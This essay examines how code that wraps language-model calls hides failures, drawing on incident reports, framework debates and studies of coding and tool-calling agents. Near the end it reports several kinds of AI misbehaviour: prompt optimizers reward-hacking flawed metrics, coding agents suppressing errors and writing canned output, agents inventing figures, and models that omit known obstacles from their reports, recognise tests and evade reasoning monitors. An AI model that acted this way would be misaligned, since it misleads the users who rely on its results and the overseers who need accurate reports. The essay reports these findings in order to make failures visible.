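Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, but the 60-day failure had nothing to do with a language model. The Mac running the assistant blocked backups to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. In the 13-hour case, the assistant had saved some notes in a file that also controlled the system. The model then answered every message with a code for "nothing needs attention", and the gateway removed the code before sending the reply, so the user received nothing.

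The "Bad Gateway" incident shows how a developer can know that a call failed without knowing enough to act. An evening digest failed two days in a row because daytime jobs had used up a backup provider's free quota. The provider's reply included this reason, but one program wrapped the reply in a general error, the next didn't read the details, and a third kept only the error's number and name. Each step was reasonable, but together they removed all the information Wu needed to fix the problem.

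Wu calls a failure "fail-plausible" when the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. Like a gray failure, it triggers no warning from monitoring, but it also gives people a false reason to believe that the system is working.

In the clearest case, a nightly job used model calls to pick out interesting points from about 290 notes and then combine them into a digest. A malformed character in text from the web cut a request short, and the program that passed requests to the model rejected it with an error. The job's logging code wrote the error message to the same channel as the results, so the job saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if the model had found it in the notes.

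The model writing the digest received these error messages along with an instruction to find connections. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent this out as a routine digest. The fix, a one-line code change that sends log messages to a separate channel, would have prevented this.

An error message could reach a typed function in the same way. If a failed lookup puts "HTTP Error 400" where the customer's message should be, `classify` still returns a category, perhaps "other" or "account". Neither label would look odd to anyone, whereas a reader might question a report of a crisis at Hugging Face that nobody else had covered.

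Accurate text in a prompt can also cause errors if the model can't tell what it is for. Another digest prompt included a list of research papers relevant to the user's project. The model inferred that the project had released something and announced a new version to the user. A wrapper that adds background material to a prompt could cause the same error, and a developer who didn't know about the added material would struggle to explain the error.

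In a third incident, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and a simple fallback put together leftover headings that looked like a review. The job's status file always recorded that a model had written the text, even when the fallback had. The reviews passed casual inspection for weeks.

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but 67 of those checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, although checks added later would stop most of them from recurring.

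The contrast between people and tests is partly due to how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test caught never counted as silent. Wu owned, built and used the assistant, and set aside half an hour a week to read its output, whereas the developer of a ticket classifier may never read a ticket. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped build the system, and no outsider checked their decisions. Any failure that was still silent in June is missing from the data, so some failures may well have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

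### How teams check answers in practice

Many companies also rely on people to check outputs, according to *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 agents in regular use or on trial. Only 31 people answered the survey question about checking outputs. Of these, 23 (74%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points) used human checks, 52% had another model judge the output and 42% applied fixed rules. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers).

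Human checks work best when people would see the results anyway. About 93% of the agents served people rather than other software, and in some teams an expert approved each suggestion before it was acted on. A wrapped function, however, often passes its answer directly to other code. The people who eventually see the effects, such as a customer waiting for a refund, may not know that a model was involved.

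For some tasks, even an expert can't tell straight away whether an answer is right. One team's agent handled insurance approvals, and its developers learned of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 had built their own software around direct API calls, whereas 61% of the survey respondents used a framework. The reasons Pan and colleagues report for avoiding frameworks are flexibility, simplicity and company security rules, so this difference is not evidence that teams avoid them in order to see their prompts. Some of the interviewed teams came from the researchers' own professional network, so they may not be typical.

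### Do wrappers cause developers to miss failures?

There is fairly strong evidence that developers miss failures, but only indirect evidence that wrappers are the reason, because none of these studies compared developers who could see the prompt with similar developers who couldn't.

Some of the evidence points the other way. The developers whom Liang and colleagues interviewed wrote their own prompts and still had trouble predicting what a model would do and finding the cause of an error. Wu also controlled the assistant's prompts, but the error messages disappeared in Wu's own code. Intermediate code clearly can hide failures, but a developer's own scripts can hide them just as effectively as a commercial wrapper.

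Comparing existing wrapper users with other developers wouldn't show whether wrappers hide failures. People who choose a high-level wrapper may have less experience, less time or less at stake, and might do less checking no matter which software they used. Wrappers can also prevent failures. Wan and colleagues, for example, proposed small wrapper functions to catch the mistakes they had found. If wrapper users reported fewer failures, it might be because they had fewer or because they missed more.

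Part of the case against wrappers needs no experiment, because it follows from the code. Take the support desk's wrapper, which returns "other" after a timeout. Suppose that 8% of calls time out, that 4% of the remaining tickets belong in "other", and that the model classifies them all correctly. The share of "other" tickets that are really failed calls is then:

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.04) ≈ 68%

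A developer who knows the usual figures may notice that "other" has grown from 4% of tickets to nearly 12%, but couldn't tell from the category alone which tickets came from failed calls.

If wrappers passed on more information, developers would notice more failures only if they looked at it. One component in Wu's system logged that it had switched to a fallback, and nobody read the message for five days. The prompt and the raw reply can help a developer explain a wrong value, such as a wrong category, but only after someone suspects that it is wrong.

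An experiment could test this directly by randomly assigning developers to two versions of the same wrapper, one that returns only the value and one that also shows the prompt and the raw reply. Researchers would then introduce a blank ticket, a swallowed timeout and a wrong category, and record who noticed each fault, how soon, and whether they found the cause.

The number of developers needed depends on the size of the effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that notice a fault in each group, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about this many people per group:

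*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If visible prompts raised the share of developers who notice a failure from 30% to 60%, a study would need about 40 developers per group to detect the effect, but it would need about 350 per group if the share rose only to 40%. A one-hour session would probably overstate how much developers notice, since people who know they are in a study look harder for failures than people whose function has worked for months.

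## Should the prompt be hidden from the developer?

Without such an experiment, people argue about hidden prompts from experience, benchmark scores and comparisons with older software. Those who want to hide the prompt generally accept that models make mistakes but doubt that reading prompts is a good way to find or fix them.

### Letting software write the prompt

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues argue in *DSPy* (2023) that writing a prompt by hand is like setting a classifier's weights by hand. Developers arrive at a long string through trial and error, and a string that works with one model or one kind of input may fail with another. In DSPy, the developer instead writes a signature, such as "ticket -> category", and picks a module, which uses a general technique to turn the signature into a prompt. An optimizer then adjusts the prompt to raise its score on a metric the developer has defined.

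For the support desk, the developer would supply some tickets with their correct categories and a metric that gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. One of the original optimizers runs the program on these tickets, keeps the runs that score well and puts them into the prompt as worked examples. If *f*ₚ is the program with prompt *p*, *m* is the metric, and the *n* tickets *x*ᵢ have correct categories *y*ᵢ, the optimizer looks for a prompt with a high average score:

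score(*p*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *m*(*f*ₚ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Newer optimizers such as GEPA also have a model rewrite the instructions. In early tests by Khattab and colleagues, optimized DSPy programs raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 33% to 82% on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on it.

Portability is a large part of the appeal. According to the DSPy documentation, a developer can swap the model without changing the program's logic. Willison (2025) relays a similar point from the writer Drew Breunig, who says a team with an optimization pipeline can easily try another model because it doesn't have to repeat the trial and error by hand. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Separating the Task from the Model*, a conference talk on DSPy, Rivest and Miller (2026) report that Shopify made one workload 550 times cheaper by moving to a cheaper model while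 keeping its tests. They don't name the two models or state the quality that Shopify required.

Rivest and Miller compare an AI program to any other function. People who use it need to know only its contract, and "they can treat it as a black box". This is an old principle in software. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), Parnas argued that each part of a program should hide one design decision that is likely to change. He compared two designs for a small indexing program. Changing how the program stored lines of text in memory affected every part of the first design but only one part of the second. A prompt is very likely to change, so by this reasoning the code that calls `classify` shouldn't depend on the prompt's wording.

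Supporters also argue that measured results matter more than readable prompts. If an odd-looking prompt sorts 94% of new tickets correctly and a clear one sorts 88%, the shop should use the odd one. Developers who write their own prompts often can't predict what a model will do with them anyway.

### Building the prompt from names and types

Meaning-typed programming needs neither a written prompt nor training examples. Mars, Sivasothynathan and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning-Typed Programming*, start from the idea that programmers already choose names that tell other people what their code is for. In their language Jac, an extension of Python, this line is a complete function:

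```python
def calc_age(birth: date, today: date) -> int by gpt4()
```

When Jac compiles the program, it saves the names, types and structure that a normal compiler would mostly throw away. When the program calls the function, Jac combines this information with the actual dates to build a prompt. If a type contains other types, as a game level might contain walls and enemies, Jac spells out each one, down to basic types such as numbers and text. It then converts the model's reply to the declared type. If the conversion fails, Jac sends the model a short correction, and after a maximum number of retries it raises an error.

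Mars and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 13 small tasks, running each 100 times. On average, 98.9% of the answers were correct, compared with 98.2% for DSPy and 90.9% for LMQL, a query language in which developers write the prompt themselves. An early draft had reported a much bigger lead, with DSPy getting only 5 of 12 tasks right. Adding a model to an existing program required changing about a fifth as many lines as with DSPy.

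They also had 20 undergraduates build three programs with each tool. The students knew Python but had little experience with language models. They had a day to learn all three tools and 90 minutes for each program. Meaning-typed programming had the highest success rate on two of the three programs, and nobody completed the hardest one with LMQL. According to the conference abstract (SPLASH, 2025), developers finished tasks 3.2 times faster with it than with existing frameworks. This is good evidence that beginners can get a working program sooner if they don't have to write a prompt, but the study didn't test whether they could later work out why an answer was wrong.

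Names and types may also leave out what the model most needs to know. In a follow-up paper, *Prompt Less, Smile More*, the same group (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2025) tested a customer service program that routes tickets to seven specialist desks. With names and types alone, Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, handled only 21.9% of tickets successfully. One desk was called `UPDATE_STATUS`, though it only looks up an order's status and doesn't change it. Adding four short notes on how to choose a desk raised the success rate to 85.6%, and two more on what the replies had to contain raised it to 91.0%, compared with 79% for a hand-written prompt.

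The notes also helped stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which did better with them on this program but still slightly worse than with a hand-written prompt. A more capable model can infer more from a name, but it has no access to company rules that nobody has written down. For example, the words "billing" and "delivery" don't indicate where the kettle ticket, which involves a late order and a double charge, should go.

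The code in another program gave the model a `send_email` function but left out the rule that it must get the user's approval before sending an email. Adding the rule raised the success rate from 70% to 97%.

Dantanarayana and colleagues read the final prompts and added whatever was missing to make sure that the methods they compared gave the model the same information.

### Intercepting the prompt

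In *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt* (2024), Hamel Husain, an independent consultant, recommends that everyone who uses these tools read the final prompt. He argues that this is the fastest way to understand what a library does, because the prompt describes the library's work in plain language. Reading it also helps a developer decide whether a shorter prompt or fewer calls would be enough, or whether to copy the prompt and drop the library.

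Husain found that looking for prompts in source code and documentation took too long, so he used mitmproxy, a free program that records web traffic. The developer runs mitmproxy on their own computer and changes a few settings so that a Python program sends its requests through it. The program must also trust mitmproxy's security certificate, because the traffic is normally encrypted. Every request to the model then appears in a browser window, whichever library sent it.

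Husain tried this on examples from five libraries:

| Library | Task | What the traffic contained |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Suggest a pet and a name for it | Two calls, the second to repair a reply that had broken off |
| Guidance | Plan how to read more books | Seven calls, five of them for separate ideas |
| LangChain's SmartLLMChain | Measure 6 litres with a 12-litre and a 6-litre jug | Four calls, with a spelling mistake in the built-in instructions |
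| Instructor | Extract a name and an age | One call, much as Husain would have written it |
| DSPy | Optimize a prompt for school mathematics | Hundreds of calls over more than 30 minutes |

Three of the five reading ideas were identical. Husain thought a single call asking for five ideas would have produced more variety, but he noted that Guidance's code made the separate calls clear. LangChain's four calls ended in a five-step answer to the jug problem, when filling the 6-litre jug would have been enough. In Guardrails, the repair prompt included an instruction the developer hadn't written, to enter "null" wherever the model was unsure. Such an instruction can change a company's data.

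These are single examples from early 2024, and the libraries have changed since. Husain wasn't against libraries in general and particularly liked Instructor. He thought code was a good way to express retries, routing and schemas, but that natural language was usually better for expressing what the developer wants.

Interception works less well for thicker wrappers, because mitmproxy records only what leaves the developer's computer. If OpenRouter then removes the middle of a long ticket, the recorded request will still contain the whole ticket. When an analyst uses AI.IF, BigQuery calls Gemini from Google's servers, so the prompt never passes through the analyst's computer.

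Willison (2025) makes the related complaint that companies hide the most useful documentation from their most sophisticated users when they hide their agents' system prompts and tool descriptions. The complaint is about people who use a finished service, but a developer who calls somebody else's wrapper is in much the same position.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises developers to start by calling the model's API directly. It says that frameworks often obscure the prompts and responses, which makes programs harder to debug, and that wrong assumptions about what a framework does are a common source of customer error. Anthropic first published this advice in December 2024 and kept it in a later version that mentions models from late 2025. Anthropic also publishes its own framework, the Claude Agent SDK, which passed on the faults of spring 2026 to developers who used it.

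### Is writing a prompt like compiling a program?

Few programmers read the machine code that their compilers produce, and supporters of hidden prompts expect that few will read prompts either. Programmers can ignore machine code because a programming language defines what each program means. A correct compiler produces programs that do what that definition requires for every input. If a compiled program does something else, the compiler has a bug that someone can demonstrate and fix.

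Wu and colleagues point out that prompt languages have no fixed set of basic instructions to translate into, so the method of compilation determines what a program means. In their example, a program assesses whether a use of copyrighted material is fair. It first checks whether the new work is highly transformative and considers the commercial impact only if it is. The program relies on the model to follow this order if it is compiled into one long prompt, but ordinary software enforces the order if it is compiled into a series of smaller calls. The two versions may reach different verdicts on the same work, and neither verdict would count as a compiler bug.

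Renaming is a simple way to test the comparison. If a programmer consistently renames everything in an ordinary program, it almost always behaves as before. Mars and colleagues tried this with a program that uses a language model to design game levels. When they replaced half of the names with abbreviations or single letters, 98% of the results were still correct, but only 20% were correct when they replaced all the names. When they used misleading names, such as "Boss" for "Level" and "Chasm" for "Wall", 60% of the results were correct.

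Even documentation can affect the model's output. Dantanarayana and colleagues warn that some frameworks copy the descriptions of data fields into the prompt. A developer who shortens a description to tidy the documentation could therefore delete the model's instructions without changing any code a compiler normally uses.

An older debate about programs that run on several computers is a closer match. In the early 1990s, many engineers wanted a call to another machine to look just like a local one. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) argued against this because a remote call is much slower and can fail partially, where one machine stops while the others keep running and have no way to determine what happened.

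Their example was a system that made files on another machine look like local files. Administrators could choose what the system did if the other machine failed. It could report errors, which programs written for local files often handled badly, or wait, which could freeze those programs indefinitely. Snowflake faced a similar choice between returning NULL and stopping the query. Waldo and colleagues concluded that programmers need to know which calls are remote. In Java's later system for remote calls, which two of them helped design, programmers had to declare that every remote function could fail because of the network.

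A call to a hosted model has all the problems of a remote call. It can also return a wrong value when the network and both machines are working properly, which a file server is not supposed to do. A developer can't see either risk from the line `category = classify(ticket)`.

*The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Spolsky, 2002) argues more generally that every non-trivial abstraction fails to hide some of what lies beneath it. SQL, for example, is supposed to let programmers say which rows they want without worrying about how the database finds them. But two equivalent queries can differ enormously in speed, and to find out why, the programmer has to look at the database's plan for running them. Abstractions therefore save programmers time at work, but they still have to learn what is underneath.

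SQL has remained useful for decades even though its abstraction leaks, so a leak is not a reason to give up an abstraction. But a bad prompt changes the answer, while a bad query plan normally only makes a query slower. Database users can also view the plan.

Parnas's principle also leaves open whether the prompt should be hidden from the developer. It keeps a design decision out of the rest of the program, but somebody still maintains the part that contains it. The developer responsible for sorting tickets correctly needs the prompt, even though the code that sends them to queues doesn't, and a commercial wrapper may hide it from both. Parnas also expected an interface to specify what the hidden part does, whereas the type of `classify` specifies only that the answer will be one of five words.

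### When can a metric replace a definition?

Supporters of DSPy reasonably reply that tests can do the job of a definition. Rivest and Miller divide a task into instructions, ordinary code for rules that must always hold, and examples of good results. If a function sorts 97% of a thousand new tickets correctly, the shop learns something about it that reading the prompt could not have shown. The shop can also repeat the test when the provider changes the model, even if the prompt stays the same.

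However, a test covers only the examples in it, whereas a definition covers every input. Suppose that 0.5% of tickets contain a threat that staff should read. A random sample of 200 tickets has a 37% chance of containing no such tickets (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the sample contains one, getting it wrong lowers the score by only half a percentage point. A table of 40,000 tickets would contain about 200 such threats.

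Optimization also inflates the winning prompt's score. Suppose an optimizer tries ten prompts on 50 tickets each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, or about 89%. The developer needs to test the winning prompt on new tickets to discover that it is no better than the others.

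Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers have another model grade the output. The grader can have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grading prompt that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

An optimizer can also raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the metric, which researchers call reward hacking. *PrefPO* (2026) found optimized prompts that manipulated a numerical limit or restricted the vocabulary too tightly, and lowered the quality of replies in ways the metric didn't measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns more generally that a score can rise while performance stays the same or gets worse.

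Suppose the support desk scores `classify` by how few tickets staff move to a different queue, and staff rarely look at the "other" queue. An optimizer could improve the score by adding "If in doubt, choose other" to the prompt. The chart would show progress, but a developer who opened the prompt would see the problem within seconds.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on tasks with flawed scoring rules and found that the optimized prompts described in plain language how to exploit the flaws. Removing those descriptions made the model behave better while preserving the legitimate gains. This is a strong argument for reading prompts that software has written, even for someone who trusts metrics. Reading can't replace testing, though, because it may be hard to anticipate how a small change in a prompt will affect a model, as Wahi notes.

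### When hiding the prompt costs little

Hiding the prompt is fairly safe if developers can measure the task, check the outputs and read the prompt whenever they need to. Ticket sorting can be measured, because staff can label a few hundred tickets and keep some of them away from the optimizer. The labeled tickets also need to include the rare cases that matter most, since a random sample may miss them.

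The checks should be in ordinary code wherever possible. Rivest and Miller show a program that extracts tax amounts from invoices for Rivest's farm. If it finds no tax, it tries again with more reasoning, and if the amount is negative, it stops so a person can look. These rules apply whichever model or prompt the program uses. The email program could likewise refuse to send anything without a recorded approval, instead of relying on the model to follow a note.

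DSPy meets the last condition because it has a command that displays the most recent prompts and replies. Husain confirmed that the command's output matched the intercepted traffic. AI Engineer (2025), in an account of another talk, also notes that developers can inspect the generated prompts when they need to. Displaying the prompts doesn't break the abstraction, because the calling code still doesn't depend on their wording. AI.IF doesn't meet the condition, because an analyst has to turn on logging before the query runs.

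Some tasks fail the first condition however good the software is. The developers of the insurance-approval agent, for instance, had no quick way to score an answer, so they would have no metric to use in place of the prompt. Reading exactly what the model received would be one of the few checks they could make in time.

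## What changes when AI agents write or call the wrapped functions?

A model can now write the code that calls a language model, or look at what comes back. The debate about hidden prompts mostly assumes that a developer does both. If a model writes the code, the developer may not have read the prompt or the error handling. An agent that calls the function has to notice when a call fails.

### When a model writes the code

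In October 2026, Anthropic published the filing for its stock market listing. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Anthropic sells programming agents and is probably well ahead of most companies in using them. The figure also doesn't show how much of that code people read before they use it.

Suppose the support desk's developer asks an agent for a function that sorts tickets. The agent might write a direct call with the prompt in plain view, which in one respect is better than a commercial wrapper, since anyone can open the file. But the function might also end like this:

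```python
    except Exception:
        return "other"
```

These two lines do what the support desk's wrapper did after a timeout. They also hide a misspelled model name or an invalid API key.

One of the main findings of a January 2026 study by Columbia University's DAPLab research group was that coding agents prioritized making code run over making it correct, and repeatedly suppressed errors. The researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit) by describing what they wanted instead of programming it. They recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns.

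Two of the published examples involve a journal app with a button for having a model summarise the day's entry. In one version, the agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real API key, so the call failed. In place of the summary, the app displayed a sentence the agent had written into the code, "Today was a good day…". In the other version, the code caught the error and recorded it in the browser's developer console, while the user's screen stayed on "Generating…". A user could notice the stuck screen, but one who had had a good day would have no reason to doubt the canned sentence.

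DAPLab doesn't give a count for each pattern, so its study can't show how often agents write such code. The study tested tools from November 2025 and didn't compare them with human programmers, who also swallow errors, as Yuan and colleagues found when they examined server failures. But someone who writes a careless handler themselves has at least seen it, and may remember it when the "other" queue starts to grow.

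### Do models write useful logs?

Good log entries would partly make up for nobody having read the code. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write such entries. The researchers took 1,223 pieces of code from 18 software projects, removed the human-written log statements and other monitoring code, and had three models put them back. One prompt didn't mention monitoring, another asked for it, and a third included examples from the same file.

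The explicit request mostly produced more logging. GPT-5.5 wrote 4.9 log statements per function instead of 2.1. It recovered slightly more of the relevant words from the original, 49% instead of 46%, but the share of its own words that matched the original fell from 33% to 20%. Examples worked better than the request. GPT-5.5 recovered 57% of the original words when given examples, and 33% of its own words matched. All three models were better at finding the right place for a log statement than at choosing what to record there.

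Matching words is a rough measure, since a differently worded log entry might help an engineer just as much. Tao and colleagues therefore also had the models write complete systems from 200 specifications. Each system was made up of several small programs that communicate over a network. The researchers ran the systems under steady traffic and introduced 13 kinds of fault, such as shutting down a database or slowing a connection. They counted a fault as visible if at least one log entry specifically pointed to it, which excluded routine records of requests.

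| Model | Systems that ran | Faults visible in logs | Faults visible, counting only systems that ran | Faults visible after extra guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

The extra guidance came from about 200 code changes that engineers had made while diagnosing real failures. It instructed the models to record details such as retry counts, timeout values and the causes of exceptions. GPT-5.5 improved a lot, but about six in seven faults still left no specific entry.

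Tao and colleagues didn't run the same test on systems written by people, so these figures don't show that models write worse logs than people do. Some faults, such as a delay too short to cause a timeout, may have given the program nothing to record. The search for specific entries may also have missed a few valid ones.

Across the three models, the logs revealed 27% of the cases in which another service returned an error, but only 1.3% of those in which the system's clock was wrong. In one published case, the log lists ordinary requests with success codes even though the clock is wrong. A wrong value from a language model is similar to the clock fault because neither raises an exception. Tao and colleagues didn't test code that calls models, but an agent's usual logging would probably reveal a timeout in `classify` far more often than a wrong category.

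### An empty answer with two meanings

When an agent is the caller, it may receive an ordinary-looking reply to a question it didn't ask. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give the example of four calls to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer:

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
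| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned a status code of 200 and no error. The service recognises only "vp", so an agent that writes "vice_president" would get zero results and conclude that companies with 51 to 200 employees have no vice presidents. The service also expects a comma in the size range. When it received a hyphen, it dropped the size filter, as the identical totals in the last two rows show. An agent might question a zero but has little reason to question 160,884, so the dropped filter is the more dangerous failure.

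An agent at the support desk could make the same mistake. If it searches for the kettle order under the status "late" but the database uses "delayed", the search returns an empty list. The agent may then tell a customer who has waited a week that no order is late.

A program can catch such a mistake if the API's publisher listed the permitted values in the schema. If the values appear only in the text of the description, software can't enforce them, and it is up to the caller to follow them.

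Li and colleagues checked 721,320 parameters (named inputs) in 2,501 public API descriptions. The schemas listed permitted values for 7.5% of the parameters. For 15.2%, they included some limit that software could check. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one limit appeared only in prose, not in the schema.

The 40.1% figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because it counts any description with at least one gap, and descriptions average 288 parameters. Only 0.3% of all parameters had a list of permitted values that appeared solely in a sentence. Among 469 services available through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' data services through one API, the share was 2.4%. Li and colleagues think this may be because software generates many public descriptions from code and copies the lists across, whereas people write descriptions for agents by hand. If so, the gap is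 more common in the tools that agents use.

### 219 altered calls

To find out what vendors do with a bad value, Li and colleagues made the same call without the parameter, with a valid value and with an altered value, then compared the results. The alterations were plausible model mistakes, such as a synonym, a capital letter or a hyphen. If the altered call returned the same records as the valid one, the service had interpreted the altered value correctly. If it returned the same records as the call without the parameter, the service had ignored the value, which was a silent failure. An empty result also counted as a silent failure if the valid call had returned records.

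They scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. Leaving out the calls that the services understood, the results were:

| Where the limit appeared | Error reported | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema | 111 | 0 |
| Only in a sentence | 17 | 44 |

Monid's software produced 110 of the 111 errors in the top row by checking each call against the schema before forwarding it, so the vendors never received those calls. The row therefore shows that a checker can enforce a limit stated in the schema, not that vendors handle such parameters more honestly. A developer who connects to the same vendors directly might get fewer errors. The 44 silent failures came from the vendors, since those calls had passed Monid's check.

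All four authors list an affiliation with Monid, which they disclose as a competing interest. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the vendors rather than favouring the company, but the results still make a checking layer like Monid's look valuable. They also report a weakness in that layer. When they sent five services a parameter that didn't exist, one call failed and the other four returned normal results. An agent that misspells a filter's name may therefore get no warning, even when it calls the service through Monid.

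The errors also differed in how much they explained. Each of Monid's 113 rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values, which is enough for an agent to correct its call. The 14 rejections from vendors read only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent has to guess why the call failed.

### Twelve models and an unpublished list

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models from eight families. One parameter selected a person's department, and its description was "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The vendor accepted at least 18 terms, including "hr" and "it", but "human_resources", "engineering" and "finance" returned nothing.

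In all 88 attempts to fill in the department parameter, the models chose a term that failed. On two other parameters from the same vendor, whose descriptions listed every permitted term, they failed in 9 of 178 attempts. Stronger models did no better than weaker ones on the department parameter because none could look up the list of permitted terms. When Li and colleagues added that list to the schema and changed nothing else, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

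In another part of the study, the agents could read the results, search again and write an answer for the user. Of 192 such runs, 94 ended with an empty result. A run can count in more than one row below, because an agent could try again and still give a false answer.

| What happened in those 94 runs | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent tried a different value before answering | 12% |
| A different value led to a correct result | 0% |
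| The agent told the user that no such records existed | 41% |
| It did so without expressing any doubt | 28% |
| The agent invented a figure | 12% |

Li and colleagues treat a second attempt as a sign that the agent detected the failure, which is a narrow test. Most of the answers expressed some doubt, so agents may have suspected a problem more often than 12% of the time. But a user who reads that the data "may be incomplete" knows less about the search than the agent did.

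The agents' attempts at repair failed. One agent tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", and the vendor accepted none of them. Another removed the department filter and received 42.6 million records, nearly all irrelevant. One model responded to an empty result by stating that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", a number it had not obtained from the service. Wu would call this response fail-plausible.

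Li and colleagues advise agents to repeat an empty search without the filter. This shows whether the service has any records at all, but not whether it recognised the filter term. An unrecognised term and a term with no matches both give an empty list with the filter and plenty of records without it.

All 88 failures involve one parameter from one vendor, which Li and colleagues selected because its list was unpublished. The 355 calls to two other vendors produced no false empty results. One parameter in those calls expected a language code, and every model used standard codes such as "en" without being told. The percentages in the table therefore aren't failure rates for agents in general. The evidence for the remedy is stronger, because only the schema differed between the two conditions.

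A different problem appeared on a car-sales service whose description read "Vehicle condition: used or new", although the service also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts, and the search returned 21 plausible cars that didn't fit the request. The automated comparison of calls can't catch this error, because the call was valid and the service answered it correctly. Adding "cpo" to a list in the schema solved this problem too.

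Giving an agent more parameters to fill in can increase the risk that it makes up values. When the people-search tool offered all 20 of its parameters, two models made up values in every call for fields such as the marker for the next page of results, while five other models never did. Li and colleagues had to cut the tool down to three parameters before they could test anything else.

### Small risks over a long run

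An agent may call dozens of tools in one task, and a later step can build on a bad result from an earlier one. Suppose each call has a chance *s* of failing silently, the agent notices a share *d* of those failures, and the calls are independent. The chance that a run of *n* calls contains at least one failure the agent doesn't notice is:

1 − (1 − *s*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

With *s* at 1% and 20 calls, this is about 18% for an agent that notices no failures and 16% for one that notices 12% of them. An agent would have to notice 90% of failures to bring the figure down to 2%.

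The services in *SilentProbe* were databases, and a function that wraps a language model would fail differently. The model in `classify` would probably treat "vp" and "vice president" as the same thing. But `classify` never returns an empty list. If a timeout makes it label the kettle ticket "other", the agent receives a normal category and has even less reason to check the result than an agent whose search found no vice presidents.

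The software that connects agents to their tools adds bugs too. Much of it follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) identified 407 bug reports that concerned MCP itself, out of 3,282 from 279 projects. Their advice includes checking that each reply has the expected form and keeping log messages separate from results. The lack of that separation allowed error messages to become a "Hugging Face platform crisis" in Wu's digest. Like other studies of bug reports, theirs can't show how many bugs go unnoticed.

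### Does the agent report what went wrong?

An agent that notices a failure may still leave it out of its final message, which is often all that a person reads. OpenAI tested for this before releasing two models in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI evidently regards such omissions as a question of honesty, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

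*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that the models did not mention known obstacles. The people-search agents had received no sign that anything was wrong, but the agents in OpenAI's tests had received one and didn't pass it on. The agent itself had become another layer that hides errors, and a better schema wouldn't help with that.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its programming agent, by adding extra instructions. Developers who call the same models through the API don't automatically get those instructions, and those who use someone else's wrapper may not be able to find out whether it includes similar ones.

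The test results may also be too favourable. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. If a model reports obstacles more carefully in a test, it will leave out more of them in ordinary work. Reading GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning isn't a dependable check either, because in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that do this.

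Developers can learn about failed tool calls from the harness as well as from the agent. The harness is the ordinary code that carries out the agent's tool calls and passes back the results. If a file is missing, the harness receives the error before the model does, so it can add a list of failed calls to the agent's final message whether or not the model mentions them. This works only for calls that return an explicit error, not for calls that return a wrong value.

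## Which return values, defaults and checks keep failures visible?

A harness can list a failed call only if the function reports the failure, and the wrapper's author decides whether it does. A few lines of code can determine whether `classify` reports its failures.

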